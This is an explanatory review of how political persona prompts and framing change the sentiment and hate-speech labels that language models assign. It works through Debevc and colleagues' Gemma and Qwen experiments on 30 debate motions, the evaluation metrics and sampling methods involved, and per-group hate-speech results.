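# How political framing changes the sentiment labels that language models assign, and how to test for it

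## What a topic-level sentiment label is and where politics can enter it

Sentiment classification sorts texts by whether they are favourable or unfavourable. Political scientists use it to measure the tone of news coverage or the popularity of a politician, and content moderators use related methods to find hateful posts. Earlier methods relied on word lists or on classifiers trained on hand-labelled examples. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can classify sentiment from a written instruction alone, but the rest of the prompt also affects their labels. The label for the same statement may change if the prompt tells the model to answer as a socialist or mentions which party issued the statement. Political framing is the general name for such additions to a classification prompt, which include roles, party names and loaded wording.

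### How a language model assigns a label

A classification prompt needs an instruction, a text, a target (the topic, person or group the sentiment is directed at) and a fixed set of permitted answers. For example, the instruction might ask whether a debate motion is positive or negative toward its target. If the text is "This house would abolish the monarchy", the target is the monarchy, and the permitted answers are A for positive and B for negative. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (Proboszcz and Cichosz, 2026) describes the usual layout for chat models, in which a system message holds the task, the classes and the answer format, and a user message holds the text. The prompt may also contain a few solved examples.

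The simpler of two ways to get the label is to let the model write its answer and take the word it writes. A language model also gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so a researcher can instead stop where the answer is due and look up the probabilities of "A" and "B". *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses this second method with eight open-weight models. It takes the raw scores of the permitted answers, ignores all other tokens, and converts the scores to probabilities that sum to one. With two answers and raw scores $z_A$ and $z_B$, the probability of A is $e^{z_A}/(e^{z_A}+e^{z_B})$. If A's raw score is one unit higher than B's, A's probability is about 73%. The label is the answer with the higher probability.

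The probabilities give a researcher more information than the written label alone. Proboszcz and Cichosz compared earlier studies of language models as classifiers and found that all of them had used only the written label. Without a score for each text, a researcher has no cutoff to adjust and cannot calculate some of the more informative measures of quality.

However, *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (2024) warns that these scores are not calibrated, so a probability of 0.8 does not mean that the model is right 80% of the time. Rescaling also hides refusals. If a model puts 2% on A, 1% on B and the other 97% on the opening words of a refusal, the rescaled scores are about 67% for A and 33% for B.

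Results about labels depend partly on how the labels are read, because a model's written answer and its token probabilities can disagree. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the answer Llama-2-7b-Chat, an old and small model, wrote differed from the one its first-token probabilities favoured on 51.4% of questions in a general-knowledge test. Debevc and colleagues ran a related check on newer models. Each model first wrote a free answer to a political statement, and the researchers then read off which multiple-choice option it favoured. Where both were clear, they matched in 95.0% of cases, though in only 75.3% for the smallest model.

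### Tone, sentiment toward a target, and opinion

A text's emotional tone, its sentiment toward a particular target, and the reader's opinion of that target are easy to confuse.

A text's tone can differ from its stance toward a target. Burnham's *Stance Detection* (2023) gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which is happy in tone but against Trump. Similarly, *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) describes a tweet that opposes legal abortion in positive language. Stance also depends on which target is chosen. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) uses a sentence from the 2012 US campaign, "Romney will be a terrible president", which is negative in tone and toward Romney but suggests that the writer favours Barack Obama, whom it never mentions. Tone is especially unhelpful where rival camps describe the same events, which is why *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse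 on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) treats it as insufficient for politically aligned channels.

Papers define "sentiment" and "stance" differently. Burnham uses "sentiment" for tone and "stance" for how a person would answer a proposition. Under those definitions, "I'm voting for Joe Biden" has a stance but no sentiment. *Stay Tuned* (Griswold, Robbins and Pollard, 2025) defines stance detection as estimating the emotive tone toward a specific topic, which is close to what others call targeted sentiment. Here, topic-level sentiment means whether a text or motion is worded for or against a stated topic, regardless of the reader's own view of it.

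*Improving Claim Stance Classification with Lexical Knowledge Expansion and Context Utilization* (Bar-Haim, Edelstein and colleagues, 2017), a paper from IBM's argument-mining work, contrasts two motions. "The monarchy should be preserved" is positive toward the monarchy (+1), and "The monarchy should be abolished" is negative (−1). A royalist and a republican would vote differently on these motions, but they should give them the same two labels. A republican who labels the second motion positive because they favor abolition has mislabeled it, recording their own opinion instead of the motion's sentiment toward the monarchy.

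The IBM researchers needed the topic's sign for a larger calculation, which also shows how it differs from the pro and con of an argument. Bar-Haim, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2017), in *Stance Classification of Context-Dependent Claims*, multiply three signs:

stance of the claim on the motion = sentiment of the claim toward its own target × relation between the two targets × sentiment of the motion toward its target

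The relation between two targets is +1 if favouring one implies favouring the other, and −1 if it implies the opposite. For example, the motion to abolish the monarchy is negative toward monarchy (−1). The claim that hereditary succession is outdated is negative toward hereditary succession (−1), whose relation to monarchy is +1. The product of the three signs is +1, so the claim supports the motion. The claim that people feel greater dignity when they choose their head of state is positive toward choosing (+1), whose relation to monarchy is −1. The product is again +1, so both claims support the motion even though the first is negative toward its own target and the second is positive.

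For each of the 55 topics in the IBM data, a single author of the paper set the target and the sign. These are the gold labels, the reference answers against which researchers score a classifier, and the claim annotations provide an indirect check on them. Five annotators judged the target and sentiment of each claim, and a separate round of annotation recorded whether the claim was pro or con. About 94% of the claims fitted the three-sign scheme, and for those claims the product of the three signs matched the separate pro or con label 99.6% of the time. A wrong topic sign would have reversed the product for all of that topic's claims, so there cannot be many such mistakes.

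Griswold and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o tweets about Joe Biden and Donald Trump, including 126 that named both men, and found that language models can distinguish a tweet's stance on one man from its stance on the other. Further training on hand-scored tweets still worked better than careful prompting, especially when a tweet named both. A wrong label on a political text may therefore be an ordinary mistake about the target. To attribute the error to politics, researchers have to change something political and keep everything else the same.

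### Four points of entry

The most direct change is to the role given to the model. A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as someone with stated political views, and the base condition is the same classification prompt without that instruction. The text and the target don't change, so the gold label doesn't either. If the label for "abolish the monarchy" becomes positive when the model is told to answer as a radical republican, the role or its particular wording caused the change.

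The source or wording of a text can also introduce politics. An experimenter can add a party cue (the name of a party) to an otherwise unchanged statement, or replace neutral words with loaded ones. These results are harder to interpret because background knowledge is sometimes legitimate evidence. Burnham defines the stance of a text as what a human reader with the relevant context would infer, and gives the example of two tweets supporting the television network Univision. Annotators marked one as against Trump, apparently because they knew of his quarrel with the network, and the other as neutral. An author's party may be fair evidence of what the author believes, but it shouldn't affect topic-level sentiment, since a motion to abolish the monarchy is negative toward the monarchy whichever party proposes it. Loaded wording raises a different problem because the new words may make the text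 more hostile, in which case the label should change.

A third kind of experiment swaps the target's name. The sentence "___ has let this country down" is equally negative toward whichever politician is named in the blank. If a classifier rates it as more negative for one politician than for another, the rating depends on something outside the sentence.

The last way politics can enter a label is through what the model learned in training. This is the hardest influence to isolate because researchers can't remove it by editing the prompt. They can detect it in the base condition by comparing the model's labels with human ones and checking whether the errors lean in one political direction. What the model learned is also why a role or a name can affect its labels at all. Debevc and colleagues cite earlier work that traced political bias from training text into hate-speech and misinformation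 detectors.

The studies are grouped by the point they test. Experiments with roles come first, starting with one on 30 debate topics. Experiments that change the source or wording follow, then those that swap the target. Comparisons with human labels, using prompts that contain no political framing, come last.

### The Political Compass Test

Debevc and colleagues take their roles from the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions and four possible answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. It places a respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, which together form the libertarian left, libertarian right, authoritarian left and authoritarian right quadrants. The test's site, The Political Compass, added the social axis because people were using a single left-right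 line for both economic policy and social attitudes. The test's main weakness as a measure of models is that the result depends on how the questions are asked. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 either how it "perceives" each proposition or to "state" its opinion, and its position moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), a bigger gap than the test's site had put between Biden and Trump in 2020. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues also found, in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, that phrasing affects the result, while generation settings hardly do. Debevc and colleagues report that newer models are still sensitive to the prompt, and that a change of language often moves the result by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to +10. They also calculate that a model which always picked the first option would score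 about (0, +4.4), clearly authoritarian, without using the propositions. To reduce such effects, they average over 300 prompt configurations, each a different combination of features such as wording, answer format, option order and persona text. Averaging does not fix problems with the questionnaire itself. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) object in *Only a Little to the Left* that there is little documentation of how its makers developed it and that it includes an item on astrology.

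### Measuring a change in labels

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the usual measures. Suppose a model labels 20 motions. According to the gold labels, 10 are positive toward their target and 10 are negative. The table sorts the motions by the probability the model gives to "positive", first in the base condition and then under a persona prompt.

| Probability of "positive", base condition | Probability of "positive", persona prompt | Motions with a positive gold label | Motions with a negative gold label |
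|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 | 4 |

In the base condition, with a cutoff of 0.5, the model labels the 12 motions in the top two rows positive, and 8 of those labels are correct.

- Precision is the share of positive labels that are correct: 8/12, or 0.67.
- Recall is the share of truly positive motions that the model finds: 8/10, or 0.80.
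- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.73. It is low if either one is low.
- Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class. For the negative class precision is 6/8 and recall is 6/10, so F1 is 0.67, and macro-F1 is 0.70.

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, needs no cutoff. It is the probability that the model ranks a random positive motion above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Of the 10 × 10 = 100 such pairs here, the positive motion has the higher probability in 67 and ties in 20, so AUC is (67 + 10)/100 = 0.77. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average.

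With the persona prompt, all the probabilities drop, but the rows stay in the same order. Only the top row clears 0.5, so the model labels 6 motions positive instead of 12. Precision rises to 0.83 and recall falls to 0.50, while AUC stays at 0.77 because the ranking has not changed. This is a threshold shift, meaning that the model applies a stricter standard for "positive" but ranks the motions just as well as before.

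The summary scores barely change. Macro-F1 goes from 0.70 to 0.69, and accuracy is 14 out of 20 both times. But the flip rate, the share of items whose label changes, is 30%, and a researcher counting favourable texts would report half as many the second time. Whether that is unfair to anyone depends on which texts flipped and on the fairness criterion.

A persona that reorders the motions can lower recall as much as one that shifts the threshold. If a persona moves the three positive motions in the second row of the base condition to the bottom row and changes nothing else, recall is again 0.50, but AUC falls to about 0.61 because those three motions now rank below negative ones that they previously tied with or outranked. A cutoff of 0.3 restores every original label after the threshold shift, but no cutoff does so after the reordering.

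The test works only if the researcher computes AUC separately for each condition. Pooling the 40 scores from both columns of the table gives an AUC of 0.74, lower than in either condition alone, which makes a pure threshold shift look like a loss of accuracy.

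## Political personas and sentiment toward 30 debate topics

Debevc and colleagues tested whether a political role changes a model's topic-level sentiment labels. They gave eight models 30 debate motions and asked whether each motion was positive or negative toward its target. The models did this without a persona and with each of five personas: libertarian left, libertarian right, authoritarian left, authoritarian right and centrist. On average, the models labeled about three fewer motions correctly with the four ideological personas than with no persona, and less than one fewer with the centrist persona.

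Four of the models are from Google's Gemma 3 family, with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the other four are from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion. Both families date from 2025 and are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to how often a current commercial model would make mistakes. The error rates are more useful for comparing conditions, or model sizes within a family.

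### The 30 motions

Debevc and colleagues use the 30 test motions from the IBM data. Bar-Haim and colleagues drew 55 motions at random from a debating association's database and randomly split them into 25 for training and 30 for testing. IBM's *Dataset Card for Claim Stance Dataset* lists each motion's text, its target, and its sentiment toward that target. The prompt contains the text and the target, and the model has to supply the sentiment.

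Many motions are easy to label once the target is known, but some are less direct. In the training half of the *claim stance* files, the motion that open primaries are the most effective way to select candidates is positive toward its target, open primaries. Another motion is that the Catholic Church is justified in forbidding barrier methods of contraception. Its target is those methods, so the label is negative even though the sentence is favorable to the Church. A model that labeled the sentence's tone, or took the Church as the target, would get this motion wrong for reasons unrelated to politics.

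The test files also contain 1,355 claims for and against the motions, and each claim's row repeats its motion's label. Scoring every row would count each motion about 45 times on average and make 30 judgments look like 1,355. Debevc and colleagues count each motion once. Nineteen of the 30 motions are positive toward their target and 11 are negative. The researchers sorted the motions into 14 social, 7 political, 5 economic and 4 cross-cutting topics.

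### How Latin hypercube sampling chooses the prompts

A label can depend on details of the prompt that have nothing to do with politics. Debevc and colleagues therefore varied five features: the introductory text, the wording of the instruction, the symbols that stand for the answers, the order of the answers and symbols, and the persona text. Their questionnaire experiment, which also varied the language, had 134,400 possible combinations for each model and persona. Testing them all would have taken too long, so they sampled 300, about 0.2%, using Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a small sample evenly over many factors. The sentiment experiment also used 300 prompt configurations for each model and condition.

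As a small example, suppose a researcher wants 12 prompts and varies three factors: four sets of answer symbols, three instructions and two lengths of persona text. There are 24 possible combinations. The researcher would choose 12 of them like this:

1. Make a list of 12 entries for each factor, using its options equally often. Each set of symbols appears three times in the first list, each instruction four times in the second, and each length six times in the third.
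2. Shuffle each list separately.
3. Read across the lists. The three first entries make the first prompt, the three second entries make the second prompt, and so on.

If a factor were a continuous quantity, the researcher would divide its range into 12 equally likely slices and take one value from each.

Every option now appears equally often, which independent random draws don't guarantee. In a sample of 300, each of four symbol sets appears 75 times. With independent draws, the count would typically be off by seven or eight, and the average would lean slightly toward whichever set came up most. However, which options appear together in a prompt is still random. The method can detect an instruction that lowers accuracy overall, but it may miss one that lowers it only with a particular persona text and answer order.

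Because the answer order varies, a model that always chose the first answer or the same symbol would answer "positive" in half of the prompts. It would find half of the positive motions and rank the motions no better than chance. Gemma 1B comes close to this, with a recall of 0.55 and an AUC of 0.54.

Eight models, six conditions, 300 configurations and 30 motions make 432,000 labels. The researchers took the labels from the answer probabilities, so the models did not write explanations or reason before answering.

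### Results without a persona

In the base condition, Gemma 27B had the highest precision for positive labels (0.87) and the highest AUC (0.80). Qwen 32B had the highest recall (0.68) and F1 (0.73). These scores are modest, given that the motions mostly state their position openly.

Each model's accuracy can also be calculated from its precision and recall. Gemma 27B has a recall of 0.582, so it correctly labels an average of 11.1 of the 19 positive motions per prompt. With a precision of 0.872, it also labels 1.6 of the 11 negative motions positive and gets the other 9.4 right. That makes 20.4 correct labels out of 30, an accuracy of 0.68. The same calculation gives 0.69 for Qwen 32B and an average of about 0.64 for all eight models. Labeling every motion positive would get 19 right, an accuracy of 0.63.

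Such a program could not tell motions apart. Its AUC would be 0.5 and its macro-F1 about 0.39, compared with an AUC of 0.80 and an implied macro-F1 of about 0.68 for Gemma 27B. Accuracy alone is a weak measure of performance on a test set with this mix of labels.

The next table breaks down the base results for Gemma 27B. The last three columns, calculated from its precision and recall, are averages over the 300 configurations, so they include fractions of a motion.

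| Kind of topic | Positive / negative motions | Precision | Recall | AUC | Labelled positive | Correct | Correct if always "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 8 / 6 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 5.6 | 10.0 | 8 |
| Political | 5 / 2 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Economic | 2 / 3 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2 |
| Cross-cutting | 4 / 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | undefined | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4 |
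| All | 19 / 11 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19 |

The seven political topics stand out. Five of the motions are positive, and the model identifies an average of two of them per prompt, a recall of 0.40. With a precision of 0.81, it also wrongly labels an average of about 0.5 motions as positive. It therefore labels about 2.5 motions positive per prompt and classifies about half of the seven correctly.

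Debevc and colleagues attribute the low recall to a conservative threshold for "positive" on political topics. That is part of the problem, but the ranking is also weak, with an AUC of 0.65 compared with 0.81 on social topics. None of the eight models exceeds 0.65 on political topics. The true AUCs may be somewhat higher. The researchers appear to have pooled labels from all 300 configurations before scoring, since their F1 scores match those calculated from the overall precision and recall. If they also pooled the probabilities, differences between prompts would lower the AUC. But pooling would also affect social topics, so it doesn't readily explain the gap.

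Larger models do better on social topics, where AUC rises from 0.55 to 0.81 between the smallest and largest Gemma models and from 0.70 to 0.81 for Qwen. On political topics, recall falls from 0.53 to 0.40 as Gemma models get larger, while precision rises from 0.70 to 0.81. The larger Gemma models apply a stricter standard for "positive" to these motions. Qwen shows no steady trend on political topics.

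These breakdowns rest on very few motions, so Debevc and colleagues treat them as descriptive. If a model always misses one positive political motion, its recall on political motions falls by 0.2. Each of the two positive economic motions accounts for half of the recall in that category. All four cross-cutting motions are positive, so precision there is automatically 1.00, and AUC cannot be computed without negative motions.

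### How much the personas lowered accuracy

The paper reports the change in accuracy from the base condition, averaged over models and topics.

| Persona group | Change in accuracy | Correct labels lost in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian (left and right) | −0.117 | 3.5 |
| Right (libertarian and authoritarian) | −0.111 | 3.3 |
| Left (libertarian and authoritarian) | −0.099 | 3.0 |
| Authoritarian (left and right) | −0.093 | 2.8 |
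| Centrist | −0.026 | 0.8 |

The first four rows overlap because the paper divides the same four ideological personas twice, once into libertarian and authoritarian and once into left and right. The libertarian-left persona, for example, counts toward both the libertarian and the left figure. Each division covers all four personas, so each averages to the same accuracy loss of 0.105, or about three topics in 30. The implied base accuracy is about 0.64, so the personas average about 0.53, or 16 correct labels in 30, compared with an average of 15 from tossing a coin.

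The group averages don't show the effect of each persona. Losses of 0.111 for libertarian left, 0.123 for libertarian right, 0.087 for authoritarian left and 0.099 for authoritarian right would produce the same four averages as losses of 0.050, 0.184, 0.148 and 0.038, respectively. In the second case, the largest loss would be nearly five times the smallest.

The differences between the groups are small. Authoritarian personas lowered accuracy by 0.024 less than libertarian ones did. That is less than one topic out of 30, and the paper's uncertainty interval for the difference includes zero. Left and right personas differ by 0.012, or about a third of a topic. The experiment is good evidence that ideological roles lowered accuracy on these motions, but it doesn't show that one ideology lowered it more than another.

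Another problem with the average for "authoritarian" personas is that it includes one that the models adopted only in part. On the Political Compass Test, the authoritarian-left persona moved economic answers to the left but mostly failed to move social answers in the authoritarian direction. Without Gemma 1B, whose answers were at chance, 74% of the economic answers pointed the intended way, but only 48% of the social ones did, compared with 50% expected by chance.

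The centrist persona is a partial control because it adds a political role and lengthens the prompt, as the other personas do, but doesn't take a side. If adding any role caused the whole loss, it should have lowered accuracy as much as the others did. It lowered accuracy by 0.026, about a quarter as much.

The centrist persona is only a partial control because centrism is also a political position, and these models answered the questionnaire similarly with and without it. The persona mainly made answers milder. Gemma 27B favoured "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 61% of economic questions without the persona and 21% with it, while the direction of its answers changed much less. Because the persona is so close to the models' usual behaviour, it may not show how much a less familiar one would disrupt them. A nonpolitical persona of the same length, such as a librarian, would be a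 cleaner control, but the experiment didn't include one.

### Which topics were affected

Debevc and colleagues don't report a flip rate, so more labels may have changed than the net loss of three suggests. Their breakdown by topic shows that the personas changed where errors occurred. Authoritarian personas hurt performance less than libertarian ones on some political and economic topics. Results on social topics were mixed, and libertarian personas clearly hurt performance less on some of them.

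The larger models did well on topics such as multiculturalism, endangered species, trade-union bargaining and intellectual property rights. They stayed fragile on mandatory retirement ages, bribery, abstinence-only sex education and voter photo ID. The researchers suggest that the gold labels for these topics match the models' apparent leanings less well.

Two of these topics show when a model would mislabel a motion by reporting its own opinion instead of the motion's sentiment. The IBM data contains the motion "This house would embrace multiculturalism", which is positive toward multiculturalism. The larger models lean toward the libertarian left on the Political Compass Test, so they would presumably agree with this motion, and reporting their opinion would still give the right label. For abstinence-only education, the wording on idebate, the debate site that supplied IBM's motions, is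 "This House would only teach abstinence for sex education in schools". This motion favours abstinence-only teaching, which a left-libertarian reader would probably oppose, so reporting an opinion would produce an error.

### Whether the personas' opinions explain the loss

Debevc and colleagues say accuracy is lower because a strong role "can pull the model toward its own issue priors", meaning its existing view of the issue. It isn't entirely clear whether this view is the model's or the role's, and the two readings lead to different predictions.

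If the model's default view caused the loss of accuracy, personas close to that default should reduce accuracy only a little. The larger models lean libertarian and left, but libertarian personas reduce accuracy at least as much as authoritarian ones. Two studies of models without personas also give this explanation little support. Sakhawat (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that a model's position on political questionnaires did not significantly predict its errors in a classification task. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of how people's political motives affect their reasoning, and found that models without a persona did not appear to reproduce the human pattern.

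The more plausible version is that the model gives the opinion that the assigned role would hold. A persona can strengthen an opinion even when the model already leans that way. Under the libertarian-left persona, Gemma 27B favoured one of the two "strongly" answers on 82% of economic questions, up from 61% in the base condition. This version also fits the smaller loss with a centrist role, whose opinions are milder.

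Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) found evidence for a mechanism inside the models in *Persona Perspectives*, a study of how personas change models' internal representations of words. They told a model to respond as an American liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and recorded its internal activity as it processed each of 9,493 common words. They then built scales such as good–bad and liberal–conservative from pairs of opposite words, and measured where each word fell on each scale. When two scales are correlated, words near one end of the first tend to fall near a particular end of the second.

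Without a persona, a word's position on the liberal–conservative scale had almost no relation to its position on the good–bad scale (a correlation of 0.02). Telling the model to respond as a helpful AI assistant raised the correlation only to 0.21. Words toward the good end also tended to be toward the liberal end under the liberal persona (a correlation of 0.75) and toward the conservative end under the conservative persona (0.79). These results are for Llama 3.1 8B, but the researchers repeated the analysis on seven other models, including four of the eight that Debevc and colleagues used, and the differences between the two personas were very similar across models.

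"Positive" and "negative" are close in meaning to "good" and "bad". If a role ties "good" to one political side, it could make "positive" a more likely label for motions that side likes, whatever their wording. Kozlowski and colleagues found something similar for judgments of truth and morality. They trained classifiers to detect these judgments from a model's internal activity, using uncontroversial statements and no persona. When they applied the same classifiers to controversial statements under political personas, the ratings slanted toward the persona's politics. This makes the role-based explanation more credible, although the study didn't test sentiment toward a stated target.

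The role might also change how the model understands the question. If a model is told to answer as a Marxist and asked whether a motion is positive or negative toward free markets, it could reasonably take the question to be about a Marxist's opinion. That would be a problem with the prompt more than with the model's reading ability. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) deliberately measured opinions by testing whether models playing social media users endorsed persuasive messages. Left- and right-leaning personas made endorsement more polarised. A model that treated topic-level sentiment as endorsement would therefore make errors that follow the persona's politics.

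Debevc and colleagues did not measure the models' opinions separately. They inferred what the models favour partly from the pattern of errors, and then used it to explain those errors. A stronger test would be to ask the same model, under the same persona, whether it agrees with each motion, and then check whether the wrong labels follow its answers. Yes-or-no answers would be easiest to score, because political lean is harder to rate in longer ones. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a panel of model judges and a group of three human annotators rated the political lean of 100 responses chosen as a hard case, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.63.

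### Other possible explanations

A shift in the model's threshold for labeling a motion positive could produce a loss of the same size. In the base condition, Gemma 27B gives too few positive labels, 12.7 per prompt when 19 motions are positive. If a persona made it stricter, it would lose some of its 11.1 correct positive labels and could fix at most the 1.6 wrong ones. A more lenient threshold is less likely to explain so large a loss, because labeling every motion positive would still get 19 right.

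Models can underuse a label even when the prompt assigns no political role. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three models on tweets about abortion, of which human annotators had labelled 67.5% "against". With a neutral prompt, Zephyr labelled only 27.9% "against", and Mistral and Qwen each labelled 43.9%. All three labelled more tweets "none" than the annotators had, and did so to some degree under all four kinds of prompt in the study. The IBM task has no neutral answer, so a model that would otherwise give one has to choose "positive" or "negative", and even a slight influence from a persona could determine which.

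Debevc and colleagues say their results show that personas change the threshold. AUC would help distinguish a threshold shift from a worse ranking, but they report it only for the base condition.

The results by kind of topic suggest that libertarian and authoritarian personas differ by more than a threshold shift, meaning a change in how readily the model answers "positive". If that were the only difference, the accuracy gap between them should rise or fall roughly in line with the share of positive motions, which is 40% for economic topics, 57% for social, 71% for political and 100% for cross-cutting. Instead, the gap favours authoritarian personas on economic and political topics, and shrinks or reverses on social and cross-cutting ones. This is weak evidence, because there are only four to 14 motions of each kind.

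Distraction by a longer prompt is a less convincing explanation, because the centrist persona also lengthens the prompt and did much less harm. In the general design, the persona texts range from a short label to several sentences, yet rewording a persona affected macro-F1 much less than switching personas. Larger models usually cope better with extra text, so distraction should affect them less, but in both families the spread between conditions grew with model size.

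Larger models may follow the role more closely, which would help explain that growth. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern on the Political Compass Test. When the researchers told models to adopt left-libertarian views, all the models with at least 70 billion parameters moved toward the intended quadrant, but three of the four models with 7 or 8 billion moved to the right on the economic axis.

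Unclear gold labels explain the fragile topics better than they explain the average loss. The abstinence-only motion is favourable to abstinence-only teaching but arguably unfavourable to sex education as a whole, so its label depends on which phrase is the target. A model may score two labels almost equally on such a motion, and a slight change in the prompt can then flip its answer. But every condition uses the same gold labels, and if a motion were ambiguous, random flips would make wrong answers right about as often as they made right answers wrong. Unclear labels would cause a net loss only if the personas systematically moved answers away from the labels the author chose, which would itself need explaining.

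The best-supported explanation is that the model reports the role's opinion, though a threshold shift may also contribute. Pairs of opposing motions would help separate the two. If the model reports the opinion of a role hostile to the monarchy, its label for "abolish the monarchy" should become more positive and its label for "preserve the monarchy" more negative. A threshold shift would move both labels in the same direction. The 30 motions include no pairs designed for this comparison.

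### Why 300 prompts cannot stand in for more topics

Each model labels 30 motions in 300 configurations, which makes 9,000 labels per condition. The 300 labels for each motion all concern the same sentence, so the sample contains only 30 different sentences. The labels show precisely how a persona affects the label for each of these sentences on average, but not how it would affect a motion outside the set.

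The change in accuracy on topic $t$ in configuration $c$ has four parts:

$$d_{tc} = \mu + a_t + b_c + e_{tc}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average change over all topics and prompts of this kind, $a_t$ is how far this topic departs from the average, $b_c$ is how far this prompt does, and $e_{tc}$ is whatever remains. If the standard deviations of the last three parts are $\sigma_a$, $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_e$, the variance of an average over $T$ topics and $C$ configurations is:

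$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{TC}$$

Adding configurations shrinks the second and third terms but leaves the first unchanged. For example, suppose $\sigma_a$ is 0.30, $\sigma_b$ is 0.10 and $\sigma_e$ is 0.50. These values are invented because the paper doesn't report the real ones.

| Topics | Configurations | Labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 300 | 9,000 | 0.055 |
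| 30 | 3,000 | 90,000 | 0.055 |
| 300 | 30 | 9,000 | 0.026 |

Using ten times as many topics cuts the standard error by more than half, while spending the same number of labels on more configurations makes almost no difference. With a standard error of 0.055, the 95% interval around a loss of 0.105 would run from roughly zero to about 0.21. That interval applies to debate motions in general, and the average for these 30 motions is much more precise.

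Ideological personas lowered macro-F1 for nearly all of the eight models, so one odd model is unlikely to have caused the result. But all eight labelled the same 30 motions, and a few unusual motions could affect every model in the same way. The motions were drawn at random from a debate database, so nobody selected them to produce a persona effect. Results from formal debate motions are still weak evidence about how models label tweets, news reports or party statements.

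### Evidence from newer models and other labels

Few published studies test how political personas affect sentiment labels, and the evidence from the large commercial models of 2026 comes from related tasks. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared two kinds of prompt for judging offensiveness and politeness, one with a persona and one with solved examples. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On offensiveness, Claude Haiku 4.5's error was 48.4% with a persona and 5.3% with examples, while Mistral Large's was 68.7% with a persona and 34.1% with examples.

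The researchers observed that persona instructions seemed to push some models' answers consistently in the wrong direction, but the effect depended on the model and the task. On politeness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an error of 6.6% with a persona and 10.5% without one. These results show that newer models can still be sensitive to a role when they assign labels, but the results don't isolate political roles or compare them with an otherwise identical prompt.

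Political roles change some kinds of labels more than others. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025) found that political personas barely changed hateful-content labels, and Debevc and colleagues found only modest effects in their hate-speech experiment.

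## Political personas and hate-speech labels, by target group

The 30 debate motions are too few to show whether a political role changes labels more for some groups than for others. Hate-speech detection is a similar task, in which the model judges whether a text is hostile toward a target, and it gives better evidence. Its datasets contain thousands of posts and record each post's target group (the identity or political group it is aimed at), so researchers can compare errors between groups.

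The wording of a debate motion usually settles its label, but people disagree about what counts as hate speech, and the gold labels reflect the judgement of particular annotators. A persona can therefore change a hate-speech label without causing an error. It is more worrying when a persona makes a model stricter about attacks on one group and more lenient about attacks on another.

### Differences between groups without a persona

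Debevc and colleagues tested hate-speech labels with the same eight Gemma and Qwen models. They balanced an existing collection of posts so that each of ten target groups had 666 hateful and 666 non-hateful posts, for a total of 13,320. Each model was given a post and the name of a group, and decided whether the post was hate speech against that group. They again used 300 prompt configurations for each combination of model and condition, 30 for each group.

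When the political role and its wording changed, the average predicted probability of hate, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied by a standard deviation of at most 0.13. When the instruction was reworded, it varied by 0.06 to 0.10 in every model except the smallest, where the figure was 0.22.

Debevc and colleagues call the persona effects modest compared with the differences between target groups, but they measure the two in different units. They report persona effects as changes in the probability of hate, and group differences in AUC, which depends only on how posts are ranked. A persona could raise the probability for every post by 13 points and leave AUC unchanged. The persona figure also pools all ten groups, while the results by group cover only the base condition, which has no persona. The experiment therefore shows how much the groups differ without a persona, but not whether a persona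 affects one group more than another.

The table gives the eight models' average AUC for each group, then the share of posts that Gemma 27B flagged as hate. The last column is derived from Gemma 27B's precision and recall.

| Target group | Average AUC, eight models | Hateful posts flagged, Gemma 27B | Non-hateful posts flagged, Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ people | 0.69 | 96% | 67% |
| Christians | 0.67 | 60% | 25% |
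| Latinx people | 0.65 | 83% | 47% |
| Men | 0.65 | 68% | 38% |
| Jews | 0.64 | 85% | 54% |
| Asian people | 0.63 | 73% | 43% |
| Muslims | 0.59 | 69% | 50% |
| White people | 0.59 | 69% | 52% |
| Black people | 0.58 | 80% | 63% |
| Women | 0.57 | 59% | 46% |

An AUC of 0.57 is close to chance. Every model scored highest on either LGBTQ+ or Christian targets and lowest on either women or Black people, so no single model produced the pattern. The four lowest-scoring groups are within 0.02 of each other, so their order means little.

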